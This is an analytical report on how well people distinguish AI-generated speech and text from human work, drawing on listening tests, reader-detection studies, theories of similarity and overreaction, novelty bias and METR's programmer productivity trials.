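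Varadhan and colleagues suspect that when a human recording is labelled, raters reward a system for resembling it, whether or not the system sounds lifelike. This can hurt a good system that reads the sentence differently. Varadhan, Gulati and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking MUSHRA*, had found this with Tamil speech. When raters could see which clip was the human reference, StyleTTS2 scored 71 and the human 85. When other listeners compared the two without labels, they slightly preferred StyleTTS2.

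*The State Of TTS* also argues that popular test collections make machines look good because the human readers are monotonous. This is plausible and fits the odd VALL-E 2 results, but the study's numbers don't clearly support it. The expressive actors passed as human 71% of the time, no more often than the readers it calls monotonous. Listeners were also told to watch for flaws such as unnatural pauses, which may have made them suspicious of real people too.

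### Customer-service calls

The 2025 result for commercial clones suggested that the gap had closed. *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues, November 2026) shows how much that conclusion depends on the setting. The human speech came from actors who had improvised calls as customers and company representatives. The team had six commercial systems speak 120 of the representatives' replies, with a median length of 14 words, in eight voices each.

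Listeners heard what the customer had said, then two versions of the reply, one from the actor and one from a machine, without knowing which was which. Half of the 199 listeners chose the version that sounded more like a real person, and the others chose the version they would rather talk to. All the clips passed through a simulated telephone line, which hid much of the difference in sound quality but left timing and most of the intonation intact.

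Listeners chose the machine in 19% of trials when asked which voice sounded human, and every system scored significantly below 50%. They chose it in 36% of trials when asked which speaker they would rather talk to. The most popular system, from Cartesia, reached 49% on that question, effectively a tie.

The *d′* measure that Holmes and colleagues used for portraits makes it possible to compare this with the 2025 study. In a choice between two items, *d′* is √2 times *z* of the share of correct answers:

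*d′ = √2 × z(0.81) ≈ 1.2*

The figure for PlayHT and ElevenLabs in 2025 was practically zero. Speech synthesis surely didn't get worse in a year. The more likely reasons are that Girard and colleagues let listeners compare the two versions directly, and that the machines had to match improvised speech. The systems also used stock voices instead of clones of the actors' voices, and received only the text of the reply, with no information about the call. Since these conditions all differed at once, nobody can say how much each contributed.

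The missing context probably mattered. Simon King, who has led the Blizzard Challenge since 2007, explains the difficulty in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2026). A person can say "I like apples" with the emphasis on any of the three words, but the text doesn't specify which. Almost any sensible version sounds fine when the sentence is read on its own, but many are wrong as a reply to a customer's question.

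To explain why people would rather talk to a voice that sounds less human, Girard and colleagues point out that a bored or curt employee may sound entirely human without being anyone's first choice. Listeners tended to favor faster speech with fewer pauses between clauses, both when judging how human a voice sounded and when judging whether they would want to talk to it. More variation in pitch made a voice more attractive to talk to, but not reliably more human. A company could therefore reasonably pick one of these systems for its phone line, but would still be wrong to say that it sounds like a person.

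### Meetings and whole conversations

In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026) played listeners a genuine recording from a real meeting and a clone saying the same words. Listeners had to choose which was real. With Qwen3-TTS, a recent open system, they chose the clone in 27% of pairs when the system worked from a voice sample and its transcript, and in 36% when it worked from only a numerical summary of the voice. The rates for three other open systems were 9%, 6% and 1%.

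There were only three listeners and about 100 pairs for each version, so the figures for Qwen3-TTS could easily be nine points off. Background sounds, such as other people talking, also made the test harder for the clones, because only the real recordings contained them and all three listeners said they had used them as clues. But the listeners also noticed that real speakers sped up and slowed down within a sentence, while the clones usually kept a steady pace.

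In a conversation, a machine has to generate the words as well as the voice. For *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 28 people talked to nine voice assistants, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly for 20 to 60 seconds. Almost 400 other people then listened to these dialogues and to dialogues between humans, one at a time, and judged whether the second speaker was a person. They judged the assistants to be human in 7% to 31% of trials, and real people to be human in 87% of trials in English and 70% in Chinese.

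Li and colleagues made several allowances for the machines. They told some assistants to play a human role, removed dialogues in which an assistant revealed that it was a machine, and evened out the pauses between turns. They also dropped many of the human dialogues with interruptions, because most assistants couldn't interrupt convincingly. The assistants' logic and memory scored close to human level. Their rhythm, intonation and emotional expression revealed them as machines, as did the absence of hesitations such as "um". Scripted dialogues that two speech synthesizers read aloud did better than most of the assistants, so the sound of the voice was only part of the problem.

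Listeners who said they knew AI well were right 79% of the time, compared with 64% for those who knew it least. Li and colleagues expect the test to become harder to pass as more people get used to AI voices. The hypothesis about salient improvements predicts this kind of learning, but the study compared different groups instead of following the same listeners over time, and people who know AI well differ from others in many ways. The assistants date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

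### Recognizing a cloned voice

Listeners are now poor judges of whether the voice in a short clip is a clone when they have no real recording to compare it with. In *The State Of TTS*, listeners suspected the two commercial systems' clones about as often as they suspected the actors' real recordings, so their suspicions did not indicate which clips were real. Scammers can exploit this, since the victim of a fraudulent call seldom has another recording of the voice to compare.

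Software doesn't reliably catch the fakes that people miss. Baroudi and colleagues tested AASIST, a widely available detector trained on fakes from 2019, without updating it for newer ones. On meeting speech, it flagged 1% of the Qwen3-TTS clones that most often fooled the listeners, but 17% of the genuine recordings. On air-traffic radio, it flagged 99% of the genuine recordings, apparently because its training data included no channel that noisy. It caught between 86% and 91% of the XTTS clones, which human listeners had also found easy to identify on meeting speech. But it caught only 36% of the F5-TTS clones on meeting speech, even though those fooled people less often than the XTTS clones did. A better-trained detector would presumably do better. Still, King regards fakes made by an unfamiliar method as a fundamental problem, and says that every detector will sometimes call a real person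 fake.

### Which claims hold at the end of 2026

King calls the latest gain in naturalness a step change because synthetic speech may now deceive people into thinking they are hearing a human. That is right for short clips. The claim that a machine can read a single sentence as well as a person was premature for Tacotron 2 in 2017, but NaturalSpeech made it credible for one reader in 2022. The best current systems can probably do it for most clear English voices. The best commercial systems can also clone a voice well enough to pass for a person, as long as the listener hears only a few seconds and has nothing to compare it with. This is not yet true of open systems in general.

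The claim is false for conversation. In the Girard study, which used systems on sale in 2026, listeners who heard a person and a machine speak the same reply usually picked out the person, even though the machine only had to speak words a human had already chosen. The evidence on whole conversations is a year older but supports the same conclusion.

The claim is unproven for long passages. The parity tests used clips of a few seconds. A listener who would accept any one of those clips as human may still notice, after ten minutes of an audiobook, that the reader stresses every sentence in much the same way. In a fair test, listeners would hear whole chapters read by a good human narrator and by a machine, then say which was which and which they preferred.

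## Machine-written text and the readers who learned to recognise it

The study of voice assistants left open whether familiarity with AI teaches people to recognize it. Research on written text comes closer to showing that people can learn to notice signs of AI they once missed.

### Untrained readers and GPT-3

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, wrote much more fluently than its predecessor, GPT-2. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), Clark, August and colleagues had 780 crowd workers judge a mixture of human writing and text from one of the two models. Each worker read five passages of a little over 100 words, either stories, news articles or recipes, and rated each from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated".

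The workers who saw GPT-2's text were right 57.9% of the time, while those who saw GPT-3's were right 49.9%, no better than guessing. Accuracy fell most for stories, from 62% to 48%. Yet the GPT-3 group was no less confident, with both groups answering "definitely" about half the time.

The workers' comments help to explain their mistakes. Nearly twice as many comments were about form, such as spelling, grammar and style, as about content, but GPT-3 rarely made grammatical errors, and its mistakes were more often factual or logical. Many workers also had a low opinion of what machines could write. One read a GPT-3 story about a pirate who would rather be at home with his wife and son, and decided that a person must have written it because a machine wouldn't understand such a wish.

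Workers who thought machines had terrible grammar hadn't heard about GPT-3's progress, so they assumed a person had written any competent prose. This isn't quite the error that the hypothesis about salient improvements describes, which is made by people who have seen the progress and are too impressed by it.

Clark and colleagues also tried three kinds of brief training on 1,170 new workers. Written advice about what to look for raised accuracy on GPT-3 to 52%, three practice passages with answers and explanations raised it to 55%, and three pairs of human and machine passages raised it to 53%. Only the practice passages made a significant difference overall, and even they made none in any single kind of text. The share of comments about content doubled after this practice, from 25% to 50%, so these workers had begun to look at a more useful feature of the text, though their accuracy had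 improved only a little.

### Editors who work with chatbots

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, report a very different result. They paid freelancers to read 300 English non-fiction articles in five batches of 60. Half of each batch came from publications such as the New York Times and National Geographic. A language model wrote the other half, fitting each article to the title and subtitle of a human one. The readers saw the articles in random order, without titles. They had to explain every verdict in a paragraph and were not told which answers were right.

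Nine people read the first batch, in which GPT-4o had written the AI articles. Four of them had never used chatbots or didn't use them for writing. They caught 56.7% of the AI articles but also flagged about 52% of the human ones. The other five, who often used chatbots to write or edit, caught 92.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 3% or 4% of the human ones. On the *d′* scale, where guessing scores 0, the first group scored roughly 0.1 and the second roughly 3.2. The first group still rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.4 for the second.

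The five strong readers then judged the other four batches.

| Writer of the AI articles | Caught by majority vote | Caught by the average reader | Human articles wrongly flagged by the average reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 93% | 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 94% | 10% |
| GPT-4o, then paraphrased | 100% | 95% | 4% |
| o1-pro | 97% | 79% | 3% |
| o1-pro, told to hide the signs of AI | 100% | 74% | 7% |

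The readers' majority vote was wrong about only one of the 300 articles, which was machine-written. For the last batch, Russell and colleagues had paid each reader $45 for a list of the telltale signs of machine-written text and instructed the model to avoid them.

The strong readers mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, including words that AI overuses, such as "crucial" and "testament". They mentioned sentence structure in 36%, such as lists of exactly three things. They also noticed quotations in which every expert sounded the same, and vaguely optimistic endings. One reader looked at names, and an Emily or a Sarah did appear in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's.

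The weaker readers considered vocabulary and grammar too, but applied the wrong rules. They took any fancy word as a sign of AI, while the strong readers knew which words to distrust. The weaker readers also expected people to make fewer errors than machines, but small errors are more common in human writing.

### What the two studies can and can't show together

Comparing the 49.9% result from 2021 with the near-perfect vote of 2025 can't show that four years of exposure taught people to recognize machine writing, because almost everything else changed as well. Clark and colleagues had GPT-3 continue a document after three human samples, whereas GPT-4o is a chatbot model trained to answer in a particular manner, which may make its prose easier to recognize. The 2025 articles averaged more than 600 words, about six times the length of the 2021 passages, so readers had more text in which to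 find signs of machine writing. The crowd workers earned $1.25 for judging five passages, while the freelancers earned $2 per article and had to explain their judgments. Neither team showed GPT-3's old passages to experienced readers, so text has no equivalent of the replayed voices from the speech contests.

The contrast within the 2025 study is stronger evidence. Both groups read the same 60 articles under the same instructions, so the gap between them must come from the readers. General skill with words doesn't explain it, since three of the four weak readers did some writing or editing for a living. The fourth worked in finance and used chatbots every day, but not for writing.

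The paper's title still overstates the result. After one reader in a pilot group of five did extremely well, Russell and colleagues looked for similar people among ten frequent chatbot users with a background in writing or editing. They tested the ten on five articles that had fooled most of the pilot group, and five people got at least four right. Four of those five then scored at least 90% on the whole first batch and joined the study, so six of the ten frequent users did not qualify.

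Selection also inflates the results for the first batch, because readers had to do well on it to count as experts. It can't explain the results for the other four batches in the same way, since those articles were new. The screening results suggest that experience helps, since about two in ten people would pass such a five-article test by guessing, and five did. But the numbers are tiny, and people with an ear for style may be more likely to take up editing AI drafts.

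### Practice with the answers

An experiment in Prague avoids the problem of selection because it assigned the training at random. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of passages, each passage about 100 words long. In each pair, one passage was the real continuation of a human text and the other was GPT-4o's. Participants had to pick the human one. Some learned after every pair whether they had been right, and the others learned only at the end.

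Readers who got immediate answers were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the others. They also improved as they went, with each further pair raising their odds of a correct choice by about 5%, while the others did not improve. At that rate, a reader who started at 55% would reach about 74% by the last pair, although the actual results fluctuated a lot.

The participants found the AI passage easier to read about 70% of the time, but at first they tended to assume that a person had written the easier passage, much as viewers have taken polished AI faces for real ones. Without feedback, their most confident answers were less accurate than guesses, but confidence became a reasonable guide to accuracy when they received feedback.

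How often people used AI made no measurable difference, which seems to contradict Russell and colleagues. But Milička and colleagues asked only how often people used language models, not what for. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes and travel tips reads plenty of machine prose without examining it. An editor who cleans up AI drafts knows which text came from the machine, reads it line by line, and works on human writing in the same week. People may therefore learn by closely reading examples whose authorship they know. Clark's practice passages were also such examples, but there were only three. The Czech experiment directly supports only the part of this explanation that says knowing the answers helps.

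### Goodman on the forged Vermeers

The philosopher Nelson Goodman explained a famous art fraud in much the same way in *Languages of Art* (1968). The Dutch painter Han van Meegeren passed off his own pictures as 17th-century works, several of them as Vermeers, and leading experts, including the collector Abraham Bredius, accepted them as genuine. The fraud came to light only when van Meegeren confessed in 1945. Goodman observed that, a couple of decades later, even a moderately informed layperson was astonished that any competent judge had been fooled.

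Goodman thought that laypeople had better examples than the experts of the 1930s, not sharper eyes. An expert who met a single unfamiliar picture had to decide whether it was enough like the known Vermeers to be by the same hand. Each forgery that passed joined the known Vermeers and made the next one look more plausible. Van Meegeren's confession moved the forgeries into a group of their own. Once people could compare the two groups, the differences became conspicuous, and further forgeries were easy to pick out.

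Clark's crowd workers were in the same position as the expert before the confession. They saw one passage at a time and had only a vague, outdated idea of how machines write. The editors in the 2025 study had two groups in mind, human writing and machine writing. Goodman's point about contamination also applies, because a reader who keeps mistaking unlabelled machine prose for human prose will gradually come to think that people write like that. *Goodman's Aesthetics*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that he thought the familiarity of an artistic style depends largely on what a community is used to.

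Goodman argued that even if two pictures look identical to a viewer today, it still matters aesthetically that one is a forgery, because the viewer may learn to see the difference and now has a reason to look for it. The same reasoning applies to a reader who can't yet tell two texts apart.

Hindsight may play a part in his account of van Meegeren, however, because the astonished laypeople already knew which pictures were forged. Allesøe remarks in *Goodman and Cavell on fakes* that knowing an artwork is a fake somehow diminishes the experience of it. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University report an experiment in *Bot or not* in which readers likewise rated a story lower when they believed ChatGPT had written it, whoever the real author was. Van Meegeren's forgeries may therefore seem obvious now partly because viewers have been told they are forgeries. The Czech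 experiment avoids this problem because its participants had to make each judgement before they saw the answer.

### A forger who keeps changing style

A reader who has learned to recognize one model's writing may miss the next model's, whereas Van Meegeren's style can't change, because he died in 1947. One of Russell's five experts caught 28 of the 30 paraphrased GPT-4o articles, but only five of the 30 by o1-pro and none of the 30 that o1-pro wrote with the signs of AI hidden. This expert had come to treat contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used both. Another expert, who relied heavily on words that ChatGPT uses often, did worse on the Claude batch and wrongly flagged nine of its 30 human articles.

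Skill at recognising machine-written text carries over to new models to some extent. In one study, three of the five experts caught at least 90% of the AI articles in every batch, including those by models they had never used, but the other two had trouble with an unfamiliar model.

Machine-written text also comes from more than one company's models. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked language models to name the company behind a machine-written text. Claude Opus 5.5 was right about 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which implies that the models of each of these companies have a recognizable style. It was right at most 35% of the time for eight other companies, and models usually mistook the Chinese model Kimi K3 for Claude.

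Van Meegeren's confession settled which pictures were forgeries. Readers outside an experiment seldom find out for certain whether a text was machine-written. In May 2026 people accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. The magazine Granta, which had published the story, asked Claude about it and was ridiculed for doing so, and the affair ended with no finding of misconduct. A reader who treats unconfirmed accusations as feedback may learn the wrong rules for recognising AI text.

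### Which readers, and when

Four people could not distinguish GPT-4o's 30 articles in the first batch from human work, while five others found them fairly easy to identify. The claim that people cannot tell was therefore true of only some readers, even in the same year and for the same texts. A study that reports this result describes the people it tested at that time, and the result can go out of date because readers learn or because models improve.

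Recent reports that people can't tell machine-written text from human writing mostly concern readers without special experience of machine writing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments with 4,600 participants, in which accuracy was 50–52% on self-descriptions, and a figure of 46.6% for poems. Sears and Weisberg found that readers of short stories also did no better than chance. But Holloway's *News Summary*, which reports on their study for an audience of self-publishing authors, adds that participants who rated their knowledge of AI highly beat chance, while those who rated their knowledge of literature highly did not.

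Other evidence suggests that knowing a subject is a poor substitute for knowing how machines write. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reports a survey in which academic reviewers in human–computer interaction judged the authorship of abstracts hardly better than chance. In August 2025 the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence invited readers of his blog to judge eight stories of about 350 words, four by AI and four by established authors, including himself. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that the 964 voters couldn't reliably tell the two kinds apart and liked the AI stories better.

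The difference may be harder to see in very short stories. 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad* describes an analysis of more than 50,000 AI stories, whose typical faults were tidy, single-thread plots and over-explained themes. These faults have little room to develop in 350 words. Lawrence (2025) himself expected human authors to win easily if readers compared 20,000-word novellas.

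The most sweeping claim of 2026, that people cannot distinguish AI news from human news, rests on weak evidence. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) bases it on 2,318 judgements by 1,054 participants. About 98% of the items were machine-written, which probably left only around 50 judgements of human text, too few to reveal a modest difference. The models were also old, and the newest was GPT-4o. The reported figures are inconsistent too, since the stated minimum of five items per participant would have produced more than 5,000 judgements.

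Machine-written text still contains signs of its authorship. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognized 97% of fully AI-written documents and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human ones. They also gave a fixed set of 860 documents to dozens of language models released since 2024. GPT-4o judged who had written the prose with 55% accuracy, GPT-5.2 with 75% and Claude Fable 5.2 with 94%. The documents were the same each time, so GPT-4o had missed signs that were present. Some of the documents may have been in the newer models' training data, but the best models also did well on stories that appeared after their training ended.

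A reader could learn at least some of the signs, since the models' explanations quote specific passages and largely agree with earlier research on AI writing, though a program may also use patterns too faint for any person to notice. None of these studies repeated Russell's test of experienced editors with text from the models of late 2026. The editors' near-perfect record therefore applies only to the models of 2024, and it is unknown how many of those editors would still recognize machine-written text today.

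## Why attention to what changed hides what is missing

Many people who read GPT-3's stories judged them by their good grammar and paid less attention to their logic, which was often poor. People may have judged AI-generated pictures, translations and voices in a similar way. The table compares the main cases.

| Case | What had improved | What was still missing | What missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
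| *Final Fantasy* (2001) | Hair and skin | Lifelike acting | Neither, since critics noticed |
| StyleGAN2 faces | Detail in close-ups | The irregularity of real faces | The judges, who took average-looking faces for real |
| AI photographs of 2024 | Whole scenes with people | Objects that could work | The judges, especially after a brief look |
| Microsoft's 2018 translations | Accuracy of single sentences | Consistent names and natural English | Mainly the test |
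| Best synthetic voices of 2013 | Naturalness | The naturalness of later neural voices | Unclear, since listeners may only have marked more harshly later |
| Tacotron 2 | Naturalness | Some pronunciation, rhythm and emphasis | The test of single clips, though a paired test caught it |
| Commercial voices of 2025 | The sound of short clips | Speech that suits a conversation | The test of single clips |
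| GPT-3's short passages | Grammar and fluency | Factual and logical sense | The judges |
| GPT-4o's articles | Long, polished prose | Varied wording and structure | Inexperienced judges, though experienced editors caught it |

These cases probably don't all have the same cause. Microsoft's raters saw only single sentences, which is enough to explain why they missed the inconsistent names, regardless of what they paid attention to.

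Attention can explain why people missed a flaw only when the flaw was in plain view, as it was in the AI photographs, in GPT-3's stories and in the torchlit adventurer that Steve Newman remembers from SIGGRAPH. Even then, being impressed doesn't always stop people from noticing flaws. Critics of *Final Fantasy* marvelled at the heroine's hair and still complained about the love scenes.

### Flaws that every item shares

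A theory of how people judge similarity suggests why a viewer might overlook a flaw in plain view. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, proposed that people compare two things by matching their features:

*S(a, b) = θf(A ∩ B) − αf(A − B) − βf(B − A)*

Here *S(a, b)* is how similar *a* seems to *b*. Let *a* be a computer-generated figure and *b* a filmed actor. *A ∩ B* is the set of features both have, *A − B* the features only the figure has, and *B − A* the features only the actor has. The function *f* measures how much weight people give to a set of features. The constants *θ*, *α* and *β* determine how much each of the three parts counts. Perceived similarity rises with shared features and falls with differences.

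Tversky argued that people give more weight to shared features when they judge similarity, and more weight to differences when they judge difference. When he asked one group which of two pairs of countries was more similar, 67% chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal, but 70% of another group chose the two Germanys as the more different pair. The Germanys were better known, so people could think of many shared features and many differences.

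If this is right, a viewer who asks how lifelike a figure looks will give less weight to its flaws than one who asks what is wrong with it. But that would make old and new figures alike seem more lifelike, so it can't explain why people would overrate a system just after it improves.

The weights in *f* also depend on what other items are being compared, and this could explain the timing. Tversky's example is the feature "real" in a set of actual animals. Every animal has it, so it doesn't help tell them apart and carries little weight. Adding a centaur and a mermaid to the set gives the feature more weight.

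He tested the idea with pairs of neighboring countries, such as Italy and Switzerland or Brazil and Uruguay. Some people rated the similarity of eight European pairs or eight American ones, and others rated four of each. On average, people rated the same pairs as more similar in the mixed sets. Being European had little effect on the ratings when every country was European, but it became a noticeable similarity once half of the pairs were American.

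Rendered hair could work the same way. While every computer-generated figure had stiff hair, the stiffness didn't distinguish one clip from another, so viewers gave it little weight. Suppose all three constants are 1, and the adventurer and a filmed actor share features with a total weight of 10. The adventurer's stiff hair and the actor's flowing hair each have a weight of 1, so the similarity is 10 − 1 − 1 = 8. When a new clip shows flowing hair, hair starts to distinguish one clip from another, and both weights rise to 3. The similarity falls to 10 − 3 − 3 = 4, although the old clip hasn't changed.

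Viewers who compare a new clip with older ones would rank the clips correctly but overrate the new one. They give full weight to the feature that has just improved, because it distinguishes the new clip from the old ones, and little weight to the flaws all the clips share. Those flaws don't affect the ranking, but they matter a great deal to how close the best clip is to film.

However, the explanation works only if viewers compare the figure with other computer graphics, even while they say it looks real. Actors' hair moved in the 1980s too, so anyone who clearly pictured a filmed actor already had an example of what was missing. Having such an example may be why judges often hear a machine's faults when they can compare it with a human recording of the same sentence. People who deliberately asked what was missing could also find it. Manovich's 1992 essay on computer graphics listed hair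 among the things animators couldn't yet do.

The theory also has less experimental support than its fame suggests. In his best-known demonstration of the effect of context, Tversky asked people which of three countries was most like Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Hungary and Poland, 49% chose Sweden. When Norway replaced Poland, only 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary. Tversky argued that including Norway made people group the Scandinavian countries together, which made Austria seem more like Hungary.

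Most of this change has a simpler explanation. Norway drew 26% of the choices, many presumably from people who would otherwise have picked Sweden. In *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, Evers and Lakens (2014) repeated this experiment and a similar one with drawings of faces, using larger samples. They found the same pattern, but it was much weaker, at 4.75% on average. They then asked people to rank all three options, so that similar options couldn't split the vote, and found no sign of the effect.

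The experiment with neighboring countries is the closest to the case of rendered hair, but Evers and Lakens didn't repeat it. That experiment showed that a similarity can gain weight, whereas the hair example depends on a difference gaining weight. The theory allows for both, but nobody appears to have tested it on judgements of realism.

### Overshooting in the direction of the news

*Diagnostic Expectations and Credit Cycles* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2017) uses a related idea to explain why forecasts are too optimistic after good news. It starts from the observation that people overestimate how common a group's distinctive traits are. By the paper's approximate figures, 10% of Irish people have red hair, compared with 1% of people worldwide, so red hair comes to mind easily when someone thinks of the Irish. Dark hair is more common in Ireland, at 50%, but it isn't distinctive,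 because 85% of people worldwide have it.

Their formula multiplies each true share by this ratio raised to the power *θ*, then rescales the results so they add up to 100%. With *θ* = 1, the estimated share of redheads rises from 10% to about 41%, and the share of dark-haired people falls from 50% to about 12%. Bordalo and colleagues say the stereotype has a "kernel of truth" because it exaggerates a real difference.

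They apply the same reasoning to news, which makes some outcomes more likely than they were before. Those outcomes come to mind most easily, so people give them too much weight. For the kind of process they study, the result is simple:

*belief = warranted estimate + θ × (warranted estimate − previous expectation)*

The warranted estimate is what a perfectly rational person would believe after the news, and the previous expectation is what that person believed before it. *θ* measures how much people overreact, with 0 meaning that they don't, and is unrelated to Tversky's *θ*.

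Suppose human quality is 100 on some scale. Observers expected a new system to score 50, and the evidence now warrants an estimate of 70. With *θ* = 1, their estimate is 70 + 1 × (70 − 50) = 90. The system is still 30 points short of human quality, but they see a gap of only 10. With *θ* = 1.5, their estimate would be 100, the same as human quality.

The numbers in this example are invented, and nobody has fitted the model to people's judgements of AI output. But the choice of *θ* = 1 has some basis in economics. *Overreaction and Diagnostic Expectations in Macroeconomics* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2022) reports that several studies of economic forecasts have found reactions to news about twice as strong as they should be, which corresponds to a *θ* of about 1.

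Professional analysts made a similar error when forecasting credit spreads, the extra interest that companies pay on their bonds compared with the government. Between 1999 and 2014, each additional percentage point in the past year's spread went with an extra 0.39 points in the following year's, but analysts forecast an extra 0.65. When spreads were low and business conditions looked good, analysts expected those conditions to last longer than they did.

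The model also predicts that observers will rank the new system correctly but misjudge how good it is. If the system is better than they expected, the overshoot makes it seem better still. The size of the error depends on how surprised the observer is, so someone who had expected the system to score 70 would not overrate it at all. This fits Newman's story poorly, because he saw an important improvement at SIGGRAPH every year and had good reason to expect another. He should have overshot only if the improvement was larger than he had expected.

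The model also predicts that enthusiasm will fade without any bad news. If no new system appears in the next period, the previous expectation and the warranted estimate are both 70, so the belief drops from 90 to 70. If a better system appears and warrants an estimate of 80, the belief is 80 + 1 × (80 − 70) = 90. People are then only as impressed as they were before, even though the new system is 10 points better.

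The two theories give different reasons why a clip becomes less impressive. In Tversky's, viewers start to notice stiff hair when they see hair that moves, while in the economists', the clip impresses them less once it is old news. To test this, a researcher could show people a striking new clip and show it again a year later, keeping one group away from better graphics in between. Only the economists' model predicts that this group's opinion of the clip would fall.

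The closest evidence doesn't favor either theory. Scores hardly changed when Google repeated its listening tests within about a year, but the listeners had no particular reason to think of the voices as new, and many of the voices may not have been striking improvements. A more basic problem is that the model describes forecasts of something uncertain, such as next year's credit spread, so it may apply less well to a viewer who simply looks at a picture than to a journalist who has seen a demonstration and wonders how good the whole system is.

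### Calling something new

People may also favor a system because they are told it is new, which researchers call novelty bias. *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes* (Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock, 2026) measured this bias by having 48 people try two computer mice, two keyboards, two search engines and two AI chatbots. The products in each pair worked identically and differed only in superficial features, such as color or font, and in whether they were labeled "old" or "new". The researchers balanced the labels, order and positions across participants so that a popular color couldn't distort the result.

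The labels strongly affected which version people preferred. In the most lopsided comparison, 77% of participants, or about 37 of the 48, chose the version labelled "new". The labels affected ratings less. Participants rated the "new" search engine up to 7.1% higher. They rated their preferred chatbot up to 11.6% higher than the other one, but that figure compares the preferred version with the other regardless of which was labelled "new".

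The labels also affected how well people worked. Participants missed their target 9.7% less often with the "new" mouse and made up to 7.2% fewer errors with the "new" keyboard. People keen on technology also showed the bias in their judgements.

Some participants may have guessed which version the researchers wanted them to like. Ma and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people favored whichever of two identical products they thought the researcher had made. Politeness alone wouldn't reduce typing errors, but participants may have tried harder with the "new" keyboard.

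A 7.1% increase would raise a rating of 70 to 75, well short of the 90 in the example above. The scales differ, but the comparison suggests that a label alone wouldn't make a mediocre system seem nearly human. Novelty bias also makes people prefer one of two identical products, so it predicts wrong ratings and, unless the new system really is better, wrong rankings too.

The bias can't explain the results of blind tests, such as Microsoft's translation ratings or the studies of AI faces. It is more likely to affect people who attend a product launch or try a chatbot after reading that a new version has come out.

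### Programmers who felt faster

Using a tool for weeks doesn't necessarily correct a wrong impression of it. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, tested this with 16 experienced programmers in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The programmers listed real tasks from large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and the researchers randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mainly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

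The programmers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Beforehand, they predicted that AI would cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. AI had actually increased the time by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

Novelty might explain some of this, since only 44% of the programmers had used Cursor before and the others may have been excited by it. But their estimate fell by just four points after weeks of work, and it would probably have fallen further if it had depended on a first impression. Experts who took no part in the trial were even further off. Economists predicted that AI would reduce the time by 39%, and machine-learning specialists predicted 38%, although the researchers offered to pay them for accuracy. Their error can't have come from the excitement of using AI on these tasks, so a widespread belief that AI saves time explains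 it better.

The programmers also made a different kind of mistake from the one this report examines. They got the comparison itself wrong, thinking they were faster with AI when they were slower. Neither Tversky's theory nor the economists' model predicts that someone will mistake a deterioration for an improvement.

One likely reason is that the programmers did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they never found out how long the same task would have taken the other way. They were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longer, with a correlation between predicted and actual times of 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. But they were wrong about AI's effect on those times, which they could not observe directly.

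Screen recordings suggest another reason. With AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's work and doing nothing visible on screen. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. A programmer easily notices a page of code appearing in seconds, but may not add up the minutes spent prompting and checking. Some participants also said working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken easier work for faster work. These explanations would fit the idea that people notice what a tool adds and overlook the time it takes, but the trial didn't test them.

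The slowdown was found with the tools of early 2025, and the belief that AI saves time may since have become true. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the original group. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), while the new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

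Both figures probably understate the benefit. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR concluded that AI had probably sped programmers up by early 2026, but that the trial could no longer measure by how much.

People's estimates rose too. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the typical respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but typical estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were between 1.4 and 2 times. The researchers suspect that people use AI for extra tasks that are quick but not very important, such as building a dashboard that nobody strictly needs.

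Looking back at March 2025, when the original trial was under way, the survey's respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable, in line with earlier surveys. Unlike Newman, who laughed at last year's graphics, they still thought the old tools had helped, even though they had much better ones by 2026. They may have been right, because most of them weren't experts working on huge projects they had known for years. But if they were wrong, they hadn't corrected their estimate after a year of improvements in AI.

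METR's employees gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey. METR weakly favors the explanation that its employees knew about the 2025 trial and adjusted their answers toward the truth. They may also have overcorrected, or have done work in which AI helps less.

### Which causes fit which cases

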